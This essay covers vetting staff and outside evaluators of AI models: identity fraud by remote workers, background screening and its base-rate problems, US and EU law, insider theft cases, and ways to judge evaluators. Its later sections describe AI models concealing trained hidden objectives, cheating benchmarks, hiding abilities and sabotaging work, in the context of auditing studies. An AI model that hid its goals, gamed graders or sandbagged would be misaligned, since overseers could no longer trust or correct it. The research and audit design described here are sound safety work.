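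Some employers have tried cruder methods. The Korea Times' *Suspected N. Korean IT worker found at S. Korean firm* (2026) mentions a widely shared video in which an interviewer asked an applicant to insult Kim Jong-un, and the applicant ended the call. This test might expose a careless North Korean, but passing it doesn't confirm an applicant's identity, and it wouldn't detect other countries' agents.

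The FBI gave employers a more useful list in July 2025:

- confirm past jobs and degrees directly with the employer or university
- meet the person, for instance to take fingerprints
- keep images from the interview, because one person may pass it and another turn up to do the work
- send equipment only to the address on the identity document, unless the person can document a different one
- give no access to any system until the background check is finished

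The FBI suggests asking applicants in video interviews to wave a hand in front of their face, which may disrupt an AI-generated image. This check may not work for long, because video generation keeps improving. Meeting in person is much better. For any role with medium or high access, a developer can afford to fly the candidate in or send them to a trusted office nearby.

The access rule is stricter than the SL5 draft, which allows provisional access, and it is safer when nobody has met a remote worker.

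An identity check at hiring also does no good if a helpdesk later resets the login for anyone who phones. In a campaign launched at the end of November 2026, the FBI told companies to confirm identity before restoring an account as well as before issuing one (조, *새 직원, 알고 보니 해커"...FBI, 북한 등 '위장 취업' 경보*, Voice of America's Korean service). The images from the interview would help with this check too.

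A developer should run the same identity checks on everyone in the same role. Mondaq's *Hidden In Plain Sight*, an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, warns employers that they must still comply with discrimination and privacy law while looking for impostors. Singling out applicants with Korean names would be unfair, and it wouldn't work because the impostors use other people's names.

### A candidate file with twelve claims

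Suppose that Petra Holm, an invented candidate, applies for a remote contract to test whether an unreleased model helps with cyberattacks. The role involves medium access and high reliance. Her file contains twelve claims that matter.

| Claim | What the checker found | Result | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. She is Petra Holm | Her passport and face match at a meeting in person | Confirmed | The other checks can go ahead |
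| 2. Master's degree, 2015 | The registrar confirms it | Confirmed | Counts in her favour |
| 3. Doctorate, 2019 | The registrar says she enrolled but never received the degree | Contradicted | Serious; ask her to explain |
| 4. Security certification, 2020 | The issuer says she passed, but the certificate lapsed in 2023 | Confirmed, out of date | Minor, unless the contract requires a current one |
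| 5. Government clearance, 2016 | The department won't answer a private company | Impossible to confirm | None; screen her as if she had never held one |
| 6. Senior engineer at a security firm, 2019–2022 | Personnel records list her as "engineer"; her former manager confirms a promotion that nobody entered | Confirmed after a query | Counts in her favour |
| 7. Job at a start-up, 2022–2023 | The company has closed; payslips from Holm fit the dates | Impossible to confirm at the source | Slight; look for a former colleague |
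| 8. Co-author of a paper on bypassing safeguards | Her name is on the published paper | Confirmed | Shows involvement only |
| 9. She led that paper's experiments | The lead author and the contribution statement credit her with one experiment out of four | Contradicted | Ask her about it; credit one experiment |
| 10. Found a flaw in a widely used program | The advisory credits a handle, and she posts an agreed phrase from that account | Confirmed | Strongly in her favour |
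| 11. Third place in a red-teaming competition | The organiser confirms it, for a team of five | Confirmed, as a team | Ask which attacks were hers |
| 12. Tested a model for another developer | The other developer won't comment | Impossible to confirm | None; set her a seeded test |

The records confirm seven claims, contradict two and leave three open. This tally is the wrong way to read the file, though it would make Holm look acceptable.

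The doctorate is the more serious problem. Holm explains that she passed her oral exam but never handed in the corrections, but she knew she didn't hold the degree when she wrote that she did. The contract doesn't require a doctorate, but it does require someone the developer can believe when she reports that she found nothing, and Holm made a false statement about herself to get the work. Her claim about the experiments is less damning, because co-authors can honestly disagree about who led what. On its own it would justify a conversation, but together with the doctorate it looks more like a habit of overstating her record.

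The developer shouldn't count the clearance, the start-up or the confidential testing against her. Experienced evaluators do much of their best work under confidentiality agreements, so a developer that treated a client's silence as evidence of lying would favor beginners. The developer also shouldn't give her credit for work that nobody will confirm, because those claims are the safest to invent. A seeded test can supply some of the missing evidence if the developer needs it.

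Based on this file, the developer shouldn't let a release depend on Holm's word. It could still pay her to attack the model and report what works, because its own staff can repeat every successful attack. If the registrar had confirmed her doctorate, the developer could reasonably have hired her for the original contract once she passed the seeded test and the remaining screening, even with three of her twelve claims still unconfirmed.

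## Background screening, what it catches and what the law allows

Holm's file contains only what she chose to put in it. Background screening looks for things that candidates have no reason to mention, such as a fraud conviction, heavy debts or a paid post at a foreign military institute. It is also harder than checking a CV. A registrar can confirm whether somebody earned a degree, but an employer that screens for theft, sabotage or leaks is trying to predict acts that very few people commit.

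### What each screen looks for

| Screen | What the checker examines | What the employer hopes to predict | What the checker is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal records | Convictions and sometimes pending charges | Theft, fraud, violence | Offences nobody reported; records held abroad |
| Sanctions lists | Names that governments have barred firms from dealing with | A breach of sanctions or export law | Unlisted people who work for a listed body |
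| Finances | Bankruptcies, unpaid debts, court judgments | Theft, or selling secrets for money | Hidden income, including pay from a foreign state |
| Foreign contacts | Travel, relatives, business interests and posts abroad | Spying, or giving in to pressure from a state | Ties the candidate doesn't disclose |
| Public online conduct | Posts under the candidate's own name | Leaks, threats, sabotage out of anger | Private and anonymous accounts |

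A sanctions match matters mainly because an employer generally can't legally pay a listed person, however honest they are. But many people share names, so the checker should compare dates of birth before telling anyone about a match.

A clean criminal record means little in this field, because an engineer who took files from her last employer will probably still pass a criminal check. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, says that most economic espionage goes unreported and that US prosecutors bring ten to twenty cases a year out of thousands of incidents. Lyons co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies defend against such theft, so he benefits if the problem looks large. Still, he says companies keep quiet because disclosure can hurt their share price and provoke retaliation from China, which is plausible.

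The review of foreign contacts relies heavily on the candidate's own answers. According to Lyons, a company has no way to know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme linked to the Chinese military, because nobody has a legal duty to disclose it.

Searching a candidate's posts can reveal facts an employer mustn't use, such as religion or illness. One remedy is to have someone outside the hiring decision do the search and pass on only what is relevant to the job, for example that the candidate once published a former employer's code.

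### Checks at hiring and continuous vetting

A background check at hiring covers a person's record only up to that day. With continuous vetting, the employer repeats the searches or pays for automatic alerts, so it can learn of a new arrest or bankruptcy while the person still has access. Employers often also monitor their own systems, for example with an alert when somebody copies an unusual amount of data.

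Most known insiders turned against their employer after they joined, according to *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025). Martin used to run the British government's agency for protective security. Even a perfect check at hiring would find nothing on someone who turns later. Fewer known insiders joined with hostile intentions, though such people may also be better at staying hidden.

Continuous record checks help only if the change in the person leaves a record, as a lawsuit over debt does. Resentment about a missed promotion leaves no record, so it is more likely to come to light through colleagues than through a database. Martin and Mercer therefore list confidential reporting channels alongside software that looks for unusual behaviour.

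### How well records predict insider harm

In 2005, the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University published a study of 49 people who had sabotaged the computer systems of a current or former employer in critical infrastructure. Thirty percent had previously been arrested, so an arrest check would have missed at least 70 percent of them.

It also isn't clear that the 30 percent was unusually high, because the study had no comparison group of honest employees. Brame and colleagues (*Pediatrics*, 2012) estimated from a national survey that about 30 percent of Americans have been arrested by age 23, not counting minor traffic offences. The comparison is rough because most of the saboteurs held technical jobs, and their honest colleagues may well have had fewer arrests than the general public. Without figures for those colleagues, nobody can say how much an arrest raises the risk of sabotage.

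The same study found that most of the saboteurs acted after something went wrong at work, and 59 percent had already left their jobs when they attacked. Cutting off employees' access on the day they were dismissed might have stopped more of them than searching court records.

Evidence about debt and foreign ties mostly has the same flaw. Files on convicted spies can show that some of them owed money, but not how many people who owe money become spies. Psychological tests don't easily solve this problem. Martin and Mercer say that narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism are linked to a slightly higher risk of insider behaviour, but they give no figures. They call the evidence on insider risk "flimsy" and say that practitioners still lack reliable warning signs.

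None of these findings comes from AI developers, whose staff may differ from the saboteurs of twenty years ago in their motives and in what they can take. There is no good reason to expect records to be better predictors at these companies.

### Recent cases at AI companies

The clearest case is Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. A jury in San Francisco convicted him in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets, according to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The secrets concerned the chips and systems that Google uses for AI. In September a judge sentenced him to a day less than a year in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller (2026) in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

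Google hired Ding in 2019, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026). Prosecutors said that the copying began in May 2022 and that a Chinese start-up was offering him a senior post by June. A check at hiring would have come about three years too early to catch the copying. The charges do not indicate that Google overlooked a conviction or a debt.

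Continuous vetting had a better chance of catching Ding. The indictment describes long stays in China, an undisclosed role running his own company there, and a colleague who scanned Ding's badge at a Google office while he was abroad. Comparing badge records with travel or login records could have exposed the badge scan. Lyons adds that Ding openly advertised the stolen designs to investors in China, so someone searching Chinese-language sources might have found him, while a search limited to American court records and credit files would not have.

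In another case, xAI sued a former engineer in August 2025, alleging that he copied confidential files before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If xAI's allegations are true, the temptation came from a competitor's job offer, not a foreign government, and none of the five screens checks for such offers.

The North Korean remote workers are the exception to the pattern because they intend harm from the start. Criminal screening doesn't help much against them either, since it returns the clean record of the person whose identity they stole.

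### Two offenders among 2,000 staff

Even a screen that predicts insider harm will mostly flag innocent people, because offenders are rare. Suppose a developer has 2,000 staff, two of whom will steal or sabotage something, and its screen flags half of the offenders and wrongly flags 5 percent of everyone else. Given the evidence above, a real screen would probably be less accurate, but even this one would flag about 100 innocent people and one offender.

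| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Honest staff | about 100 | about 1,898 | 1,998 |
| Total | about 101 | about 1,899 | 2,000 |

The chance that a flagged person is an offender is the number of correct flags divided by the number of all flags, which is 1/101, or about 1 percent. The flag does carry some information, because it raises the chance roughly tenfold from 1 in 1,000. But an employer that dismissed everyone flagged would lose 100 honest people to remove one offender, and would still employ the other offender.

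Passing the screen also proves little, because it lowers the chance that someone is an offender only from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 1,900.

Catching more offenders hardly improves these odds. If the screen caught both offenders, it would yield about 102 flags, of which 2 would be right. Reducing the share of non-offenders who are flagged from 5 percent to 0.5 percent helps far more, leaving about 11 flags, of which 1 would be right. An employer can reduce wrong flags by ignoring records unrelated to the job, such as an old conviction for drunk driving.

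A flag is also more likely to be right where offenders are concentrated. If a hostile state has placed one agent among 20 people who can copy the weights, the same screen has a 50% chance of flagging the agent and will flag about one honest person on average, so roughly a third of flags will be right. That is a strong reason to spend the screening budget on a few roles with high access.

Repeated screening also wrongly flags more people over time. If each round flagged a random 5 percent of honest staff, about 26 percent would have been flagged at least once after six rounds, which is roughly the number of rounds the SL5 draft implies over ten years for its lowest level. In practice the share would be lower, because the same old debt will often trigger the same flag each time, but the number of alerts still grows faster than the number of offenders.

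### What to do with a flag

Investigating 101 flags at five hours each would take one investigator about three months, which is feasible for a company with 2,000 staff. The investigator should first check whether the record belongs to the person flagged, then ask them to explain it, and then look for evidence of a different kind.

Suppose an alert shows a $60,000 court judgment against a researcher with access to the weights. She explains that it is for a disputed hospital bill, and the court file shows the same. The investigator checks whether she has copied unusual amounts of data and finds that she hasn't. The investigator should then close the case with a short note of the reasons, and the alert should not count against her when she next applies for promotion.

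If the logs had shown unusual copying, the developer would have had good reason to investigate further, but not to conclude that she was a thief. She may have been moving files for a legitimate experiment. If a second test were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, someone who failed both would have about a 1 in 11 chance of being an offender. A sensible response would be to require a colleague's approval for her work on the weights until someone has found out why she copied the files.

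### What the law requires before a refusal

The main US statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which despite its name covers criminal and other background reports as well as credit. It applies when an employer buys a report from a screening company. Many leading developers have their headquarters in California, which adds the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, covering reports on someone's character, reputation and way of life, and the Fair Chance Act, covering convictions. For a candidate with a conviction, the combined procedure is roughly this:

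1. Tell the candidate in a separate written notice that the company will order a report, what it will cover and who will prepare it. Get written permission and offer a copy.
2. Make a conditional job offer before asking about convictions or looking them up.
3. If a conviction turns up, assess how serious it was, how long ago it happened and how it relates to the duties of this job.
4. Before refusing, send a preliminary notice that names the conviction. Enclose the report and a summary of the candidate's federal rights, and explain how to respond.
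5. Wait at least five business days. Allow five more if the candidate disputes the record in writing and needs time to gather evidence.
6. Consider the reply. If the answer is still no, send a final notice that names the screening company and explains how to dispute the report and how to complain to the state's Civil Rights Department.

When an employer rejects a candidate over something in a bought report other than a criminal record, such as a debt, the Fair Chance Act steps don't apply. The employer must still send the candidate the report before refusing and a notice afterwards. California also generally bars employers from using credit reports, with exceptions that include some jobs with access to trade secrets. That exception would probably cover a custodian of model weights, but probably not an office manager.

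The federal Fair Credit Reporting Act doesn't cover searches an employer runs itself, but California requires the employer to give the person a copy of any public records it finds, unless the person has waived that right or the employer is investigating suspected misconduct. California also usually bars screening companies from reporting convictions more than seven years old.

These rules can be too slow for AI testing, since the wait in step 5 alone could last longer than an evaluation as short as SecureBio's. They apply most clearly to a developer's own hires. When an outside evaluator employs the tester, the contract should specify who orders the report, who sees it and who handles disputes.

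Other industries also have trouble with background checks. SIFMA, the US securities industry's trade association, named legal and practical barriers to them among its reasons for updating the *Insider Threat Best Practices Guide* (2024). Federal law helps banks by barring them from hiring people with certain convictions for dishonesty unless an exception applies or a regulator agrees. No equivalent law covers AI developers, so they have to justify each refusal themselves.

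### Criminal records in the UK and the EU

British and European law on background screening starts from data protection. UK employers who screen people must follow the Data Protection Act and the UK version of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), according to the counter-terrorism advice site ProtectUK.

For most jobs, a British employer can ask only for a basic check, which leaves out "spent" convictions, those old enough that people no longer have to disclose them. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of a year or less becomes spent one year after it ends. Someone who served a term as short as Ding's for stealing AI designs would soon have a clean basic check. Fuller checks are available for listed occupations such as nursing, and for national security vetting, but a private AI developer can't order them just because it considers a job sensitive.

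In the EU, Article 10 of the GDPR allows private employers to process data on convictions only where EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. The candidate's consent is not enough by itself, and regulators doubt that someone who needs a job can freely refuse. National rules differ. German employers, for instance, can generally ask only about convictions relevant to the post. A developer with offices in several countries therefore can't run the same criminal check everywhere, and may have to rely more on references, access limits and monitoring, which the law also restricts.

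### What the EU's Code of Practice asks for

The EU also encourages checks on the people with the most dangerous access. Developers can use its voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, the safety and security chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models.

Signatories commit to background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to an unreleased model's weights. The commitment also covers people with access to the systems that control who can reach the weights, so an administrator who never works with a model still needs a check.

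The Code doesn't specify what a background check must contain, how far back it should go or how often to repeat it, so a search of one criminal register might satisfy the wording. A signatory can also replace the checks with another measure that protects the weights equally well, provided it justifies the substitution in its report to the EU's AI Office. This option is useful in countries where employers can't lawfully see criminal records, because a voluntary code is unlikely to count as the legal authorisation that Article 10 requires.

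The Code also requires signatories to set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders, and to test their insider defences through "periodic personnel integrity testing". It doesn't define that phrase, which might mean sending staff a fake offer of money for access and seeing who reports it. Such a test would examine how people behave now, which a search of old records can't do, but staff who discover that their employer tries to entrap them may trust it less.

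The duty to run background checks depends on access to the model's weights, so a tester who only queries an unreleased model through a secure interface seems to fall outside it. The Code calls for expertise, information security and confidentiality from outside evaluators, who are subject to the same checks if they have access to the weights.

### Nationality and foreign contacts

The sharpest dispute over screening in 2026 concerned nationality and began with the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said it understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards of its Fable 5 model. Nothing in the statement suggests that any employee did anything wrong.

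The legal basis was uncertain. Commerce relied partly on a rule about exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, but the letter covered people of every foreign nationality. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls that unprecedented. The firm also notes that Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

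On 26 June, Commerce exempted Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, one of the two models covered. Four days later, it lifted the controls on both. The withdrawal expressly included "deemed exports", according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States. Because Commerce lifted the controls for those two models only, the government could try the same approach with another model.

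The argument for looking at foreign ties is serious. Lyons testified that Chinese citizens face prison if they refuse requests from their government, and that state talent programmes offer signing bonuses of half a million dollars or more. Even a loyal researcher with parents in China could come under pressure that her colleagues never will.

Nationality is still a poor measure of that pressure. Suppose 800 of the 2,000 staff are foreign nationals and both offenders are among them. A rule that flags all 800 catches both, but only 1 in 400 of the people it flags is an offender, about four times worse than the screen in the earlier example. A rule aimed only at Chinese nationals can also miss people who work for China. Lyons cites American Superconductor, a US firm that lost over a billion dollars in market value after a Chinese customer recruited one of its employees, a Serbian working in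 Austria, to hand over source code.

Reviewing a person's actual contacts is more precise than judging by nationality. Just Security points out that even the US arms-export rules have a provision that lets companies screen for substantive contacts, under which nationality alone doesn't bar access. But the same rules have a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so a developer may have to keep them out of tests designed to draw weapons-related information from a model. US law otherwise restricts discrimination by national origin and citizenship, and export controls give employers no general permission to hire only Americans. The safest practice is to ask everyone in the same role, including citizens, the same questions about travel, money and contacts.

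### Whether to override California's disclosure rules

Private employers are badly placed to answer those questions, but the government may help. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) told defence, energy and intelligence officials to form partnerships with willing companies within 120 days, a deadline that passed in early October. The partnerships "may include" assistance with personnel vetting, but the memorandum doesn't guarantee it or specify which staff it would cover or what a company would learn about them.

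Lyons also wants companies to have more freedom. He argues that California's act can prevent them from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate has a right to see the report and a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to its subject. If the candidate is an agent, the report could show her handlers what the company knows and how it found out. Just Security proposes that Congress override the relevant state procedures for a defined set of sensitive AI roles and leave the protections in place for everyone else.

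The best argument for keeping the rules is the low base rate, which makes about 100 of 101 flags wrong. Often only the person flagged can explain that the record belongs to somebody else, or that the "foreign business partner" is a cousin who owns a bakery. If the process were secret, nobody would correct those errors, and the developer would never find out how often its screen was wrong.

An override of California law might also achieve less than its supporters expect. The federal act would still require an employer to give someone a copy of a purchased report before rejecting them because of it, and its exception for national security investigations covers only government agencies. California's act already relaxes its notice requirements when an employer orders a report because it suspects misconduct. An override would therefore mainly affect routine screening of people who aren't yet under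 suspicion, who are also the most likely to be flagged by mistake.

Just Security's better suggestion is for the government to keep the sensitive intelligence and send the developer only a recommendation about access. The government can see things that no screening company can, perhaps including the second salary. But the memorandum creates no rights that a rejected researcher could enforce, and official checks can fail, as a US clearance contractor has shown. Applicants for US security clearances normally get written reasons, as far as secrecy permits, and a chance to appeal. A researcher who loses access to a model on the government's advice should get at least the same.

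## Judging the quality of past evaluations and red-teaming

An evaluator can have a spotless background and still be bad at finding flaws. The list of past clients and reports that evaluators often offer as evidence of skill shows only experience. Clients rarely learn what an evaluator missed, so a firm can do poor work for years without losing clients. A developer that wants a quick, favourable report may even prefer such a firm.

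After confirming that the candidate did the listed work, a checker can judge its quality by rerunning an earlier evaluation, comparing that evaluation's conclusions with what later emerged about the same model, scoring the candidate's past forecasts, or setting a seeded test.

### Experience, interviews and work samples

Hiring researchers rate methods of choosing staff by the correlation between candidates' scores and their job performance. A correlation of 0 means the method is no better than chance, and 1 means it predicts performance perfectly. *The value of assessment tools in personnel selection*, a paper by Hudson Solutions, which sells such tools, lists estimates by the researcher Sackett and colleagues. The last column below converts each correlation into the chance that the higher-scoring of two candidates will also do the job better, assuming that scores and performance both follow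 a bell curve.

| Method | Correlation with job performance | Chance of picking the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 64% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 63% |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 61% |
| Unstructured interview | 0.19 | 56% |
| Years of experience | 0.07 | 52% |

Years of experience predict job performance only slightly better than chance. A work sample, in which the candidate does a piece of the actual job, is clearly better, though less so than researchers used to think. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* gives an estimate for work samples that is 0.21 lower than the old one. Structured interviews, which put the same questions to everyone and score the answers by fixed rules, predict performance best, and an employer that can use both methods has no reason to choose between them.

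These estimates cover many kinds of job, and nobody has produced similar ones for AI evaluators. The closest evidence weakly supports the same conclusion. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026), 25 people audited AI safety projects, some of which a researcher had deliberately corrupted. Among the 15 auditors who described their experience in machine learning and AI safety, the more experienced ones did not clearly do better. Auditors also didn't improve with practice during the study. However, some experience categories contained only one or two people, and Shenoy and colleagues think auditors with more experience of safety research might do significantly better. A developer should still want experienced people, but it should test them too.

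### What a count of findings hides

A red-teamer who finds nothing may have tested a sound system or missed a flaw. A skilled red-teamer and a weak one could write identical clean reports, but the weak one's are more likely to be wrong. Suppose that 50 out of 100 models have a serious flaw, and that a skilled red-teamer finds four out of five of those flaws. She reports no flaw in 60 models, the 50 sound ones and the 10 where she missed the flaw, so one in six of her clean reports is wrong. A weak red-teamer who finds one out of five reports no flaw in 90 models, and 40 of those reports are wrong.

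A red-teamer may report many findings because the target was easy or the tools were good. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) had 71 people attack an AI shopping assistant with and without help from AI agents. On average, 4.0 percent of their attacks succeeded without help and 14.2 percent with it. The same people took part in both conditions, so anyone comparing two CVs by the number of successful attacks could mistake better software for a better red-teamer. A fair comparison needs the same target, tools and time.

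One impressive discovery is also weak evidence that an evaluation was thorough. In one corrupted project in the study by Shenoy and colleagues, four of five auditors fully identified one serious flaw and the fifth partly identified it, but none found the other two.

### What evaluators may publish

Confidentiality makes the public record a poor sample of an evaluator's work. Reuters reported in October 2026 that some contracts, including one it had seen, can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Two people familiar with the negotiations over embedded evaluation said that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies were worried that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors.

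Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports from new evaluators. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. It said that its standard practice is to redact confidential information, and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions.

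Anthropic gave more details of its position in mid-October. It is developing three tiers of access, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper two can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions, which they may challenge in public. METR is in the top tier and SecureBio in the lowest. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Any comparison of the two organisations' published work on Anthropic's models should therefore account for the different rules they work under.

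Approval rights can also make a lenient evaluator look more productive than a strict one. Suppose evaluators A and B each assess ten models. A finds serious problems in six, and B, who is less thorough, finds them in one. If developers approve every mild report and block half of the critical ones, A publishes seven reports and B publishes nine or ten. These numbers are invented, and Reuters doesn't say how often developers block reports, but the bias would exist at any rate of blocking if developers blocked mainly critical reports.

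Evaluators may also soften a report without a veto from the developer. METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report on the Hugging Face attack in response to OpenAI's feedback, according to Reuters. They stood by their findings and said the report was missing nothing important to their conclusions apart from OpenAI's redactions. But they also said their drafting and redaction decisions were shaped by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents.

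A checker can correct for some of this by asking the evaluator how many assessments it has done in total, how many it published, and who decided not to publish the rest. Past clients can often confirm a count without revealing any findings. A developer considering rehiring an evaluator has more evidence than the public, because it already holds every report the evaluator wrote about the developer's models.

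### Rerunning an earlier evaluation

The checker, not the candidate, should choose which evaluation to rerun, preferably one that influenced a decision. Someone who hasn't seen the original result then repeats all or part of the evaluation from the records. If the new result differs, the checker runs the evaluation a few more times, because models' answers vary, and asks the candidate to explain any remaining gap.

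Reproducing a past evaluation requires the exact version of the model, every prompt and setting, the tools the model could use, the scoring rules, and the model's full responses, including those from abandoned runs. Park and colleagues interviewed four people who do responsible-AI work in industry about what they needed from an audit. The interviewees wanted to know what the auditors had covered and how they had reached their findings, and to be able to repeat successful attacks after a fix. Where AI agents had helped with the audit, they also wanted evidence of how good the agents were. An evaluator who can't supply such records may still have done good work, but nobody can check it by reproducing it.

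Rerunning past tests is a good way to expose invented results. A contractor who billed for forty tests but ran twenty-five would have no responses to show for the other fifteen. The main practical obstacle is that the developer may have changed or withdrawn the model, and the checker would then need the developer's help to get the old version.

Rerunning an evaluation can mislead when the original was badly designed, because a faithful rerun repeats the mistake. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes an automated search for ways to cheat on benchmarks for AI agents, the standard task sets developers use to compare them. Every benchmark examined had major design flaws, and on all but one the exploits worked on at least 90 percent of the tasks. If a model had cheated its way to a high score on one of them, a second run could produce the same score. The checker should first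 read the test and ask how a model could score well without having the ability in question. A successful rerun also doesn't show that the original test environment could contain the model. Failure to contain a model is a separate problem, and it caused real damage in 2026.

### Comparing conclusions with later evidence

A checker can also compare an evaluator's old conclusions with what people have since learned about the model. The checker records the date and exact wording of each conclusion, then looks for later evidence about the same version of the model in incident reports, other evaluators' findings and the developer's updates. The checker then marks each conclusion as supported, contradicted or untested. For each contradiction, the checker asks whether the evaluator could have found the problem with the access and time available. A problem SecureBio missed in its four days with Astra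 would count less against it than the same problem missed after four weeks.

An evaluation can be sound even if the model later does something the evaluator didn't find. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model failed to break into a practice network in 50 attempts. Six months later, a criminal uses the same model, with better tools, to break into a real network. If the report stated which tools the model had, it was accurate. If it concluded that the model "cannot carry out cyberattacks", the evaluator claimed more than the test supported, and the checker should count that against them.

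An evaluator's conclusion may go uncontradicted because it was right, because the developer strengthened the safeguards after reading it, or because nobody looked again. Judging evaluators by whether their conclusions held up also rewards vagueness. An evaluator who writes only that "some risks may remain" will never be wrong, so the checker should record how many conclusions were specific enough to be proved wrong.

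### Scoring forecasts

Some evaluators give probabilities for events, such as a 20 percent chance that outsiders will get past a model's safeguards within three months. Once the outcome is known, a checker can compute the forecast's Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A 20 percent forecast scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0.25.

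In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, auditors estimated the probability that each project was corrupt. Their average score was 0.264, slightly worse than if they had answered 50 percent every time. Among the 14 people who completed at least three audits, individual averages ranged from 0.184 to 0.388. Differences in project difficulty explain some of this gap, which shrank when the researchers compared each auditor only with others who had audited the same projects. The researchers also warn that three or so audits are too few to measure anyone's skill.

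To use this test, the checker needs every dated forecast the evaluator has made and clear rules for deciding whether each event happened. An evaluator who has never written down a probability has no record to score, but a developer can start one by asking for forecasts during a trial contract.

The main risk in scoring forecasts is that easy questions make an evaluator look skilled. Someone who gives a 1 percent chance to events that happen one time in a hundred will score about 0.01 without knowing anything about the individual cases. The checker should compare the evaluator with someone who always gives the usual rate, or with other people who answered the same questions. A poor forecaster may still be a good evaluator, because people run experiments when they can't reliably predict the results. Shenoy and colleagues asked researchers to predict the results of six planned experiments, and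 the researchers scored only 54 percent on average, even with half credit for partly correct answers.

### The hidden-objective experiment

Someone checking past evaluations or forecasts can't be sure what a better evaluator would have found. In a seeded test, the examiner plants the flaws and so knows what there is to find.

In 2025 Anthropic ran an experiment that can serve as a model for such tests. Its researchers trained a version of Claude to pursue high scores from the automated graders used in AI training, even where this made its answers worse for users. They invented 52 biases for those graders, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, and taught Claude about them. They then trained it to conceal its objective when asked about it. Four teams of researchers who didn't know the objective tried to find it, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced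 Claude to become deceptive*.

Three teams had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth team, which could only send the model questions and read its answers, failed despite extensive efforts.

The fourth team's failure is weak evidence about its members' skill, because they had access to neither the model's internal workings nor its training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, a later paper on automated auditors, reports that tools for studying the internals and a tool for searching the data were key to solving the same puzzle. A developer that wants to compare auditors must therefore give them all the same access. It should be the access they would have in the job, since someone who excels with access to a model's weights may be ordinary without it.

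Apart from the unequal access, the design is well suited to testing people. The examiner can score every answer against a known truth, and several auditors can examine identical copies of the model. A superficial audit will fail because the model doesn't reveal its objective in ordinary conversation. Seeded tests like this would let people prove they can find hidden goals. Samuel Marks, one of the lead researchers, told VentureBeat that a developer could one day give a new model to people with that proven ability, and be somewhat reassured if they found no hidden goals.

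### How to run a seeded test

Suppose the developer wants to test Petra Holm, whose earlier work for another developer nobody would confirm.

1. List the kinds of flaw the job requires her to find, and plant examples of several kinds in practice systems. Don't rely on one kind, since she may happen to know it well.
2. Confirm that each planted flaw actually affects the system's behaviour, and write the answer key before she starts.
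3. Include some systems with no planted flaws, and don't tell her how many.
4. Give her the access, tools and time she would have in the job.
5. Ask for written findings, each with a probability, before revealing anything.
6. Have someone who doesn't know whose report it is count the flaws found, the flaws missed and the false alarms.

Other people's results on the same systems matter as much as the answer key, because they show how hard the test was. The developer should also run an AI auditor on those systems, since a candidate who finds less than the developer's own software may add little. In the study by Shenoy and colleagues, Claude Fable 5.1 fully identified 32 percent of the planted flaws, against 17 percent for people who had help from older AI models, though the gap could be due to chance.

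Some test material is public. Anthropic has released a copy of the hidden-objective model, built on an openly available model, together with its training data. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 public models with 14 hidden behaviours between them. These models are useful for practice, but a candidate may already know the answers, so a developer needs private systems for the test itself.

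### Results from people who looked for planted flaws

At least three groups have since measured how well people do on tests of this kind.

| Study | Who searched | What they had to find | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taylor and colleagues | One team of three or four | Which of five models were hiding their abilities | 160 person-hours, then 80 more | 1 of 5 models classified correctly, then 2 of 5 |
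| Treutlein and colleagues | One Anthropic researcher with an automated agent | Which of five models would sabotage the company's work | 2 hours | 5 of 5 |
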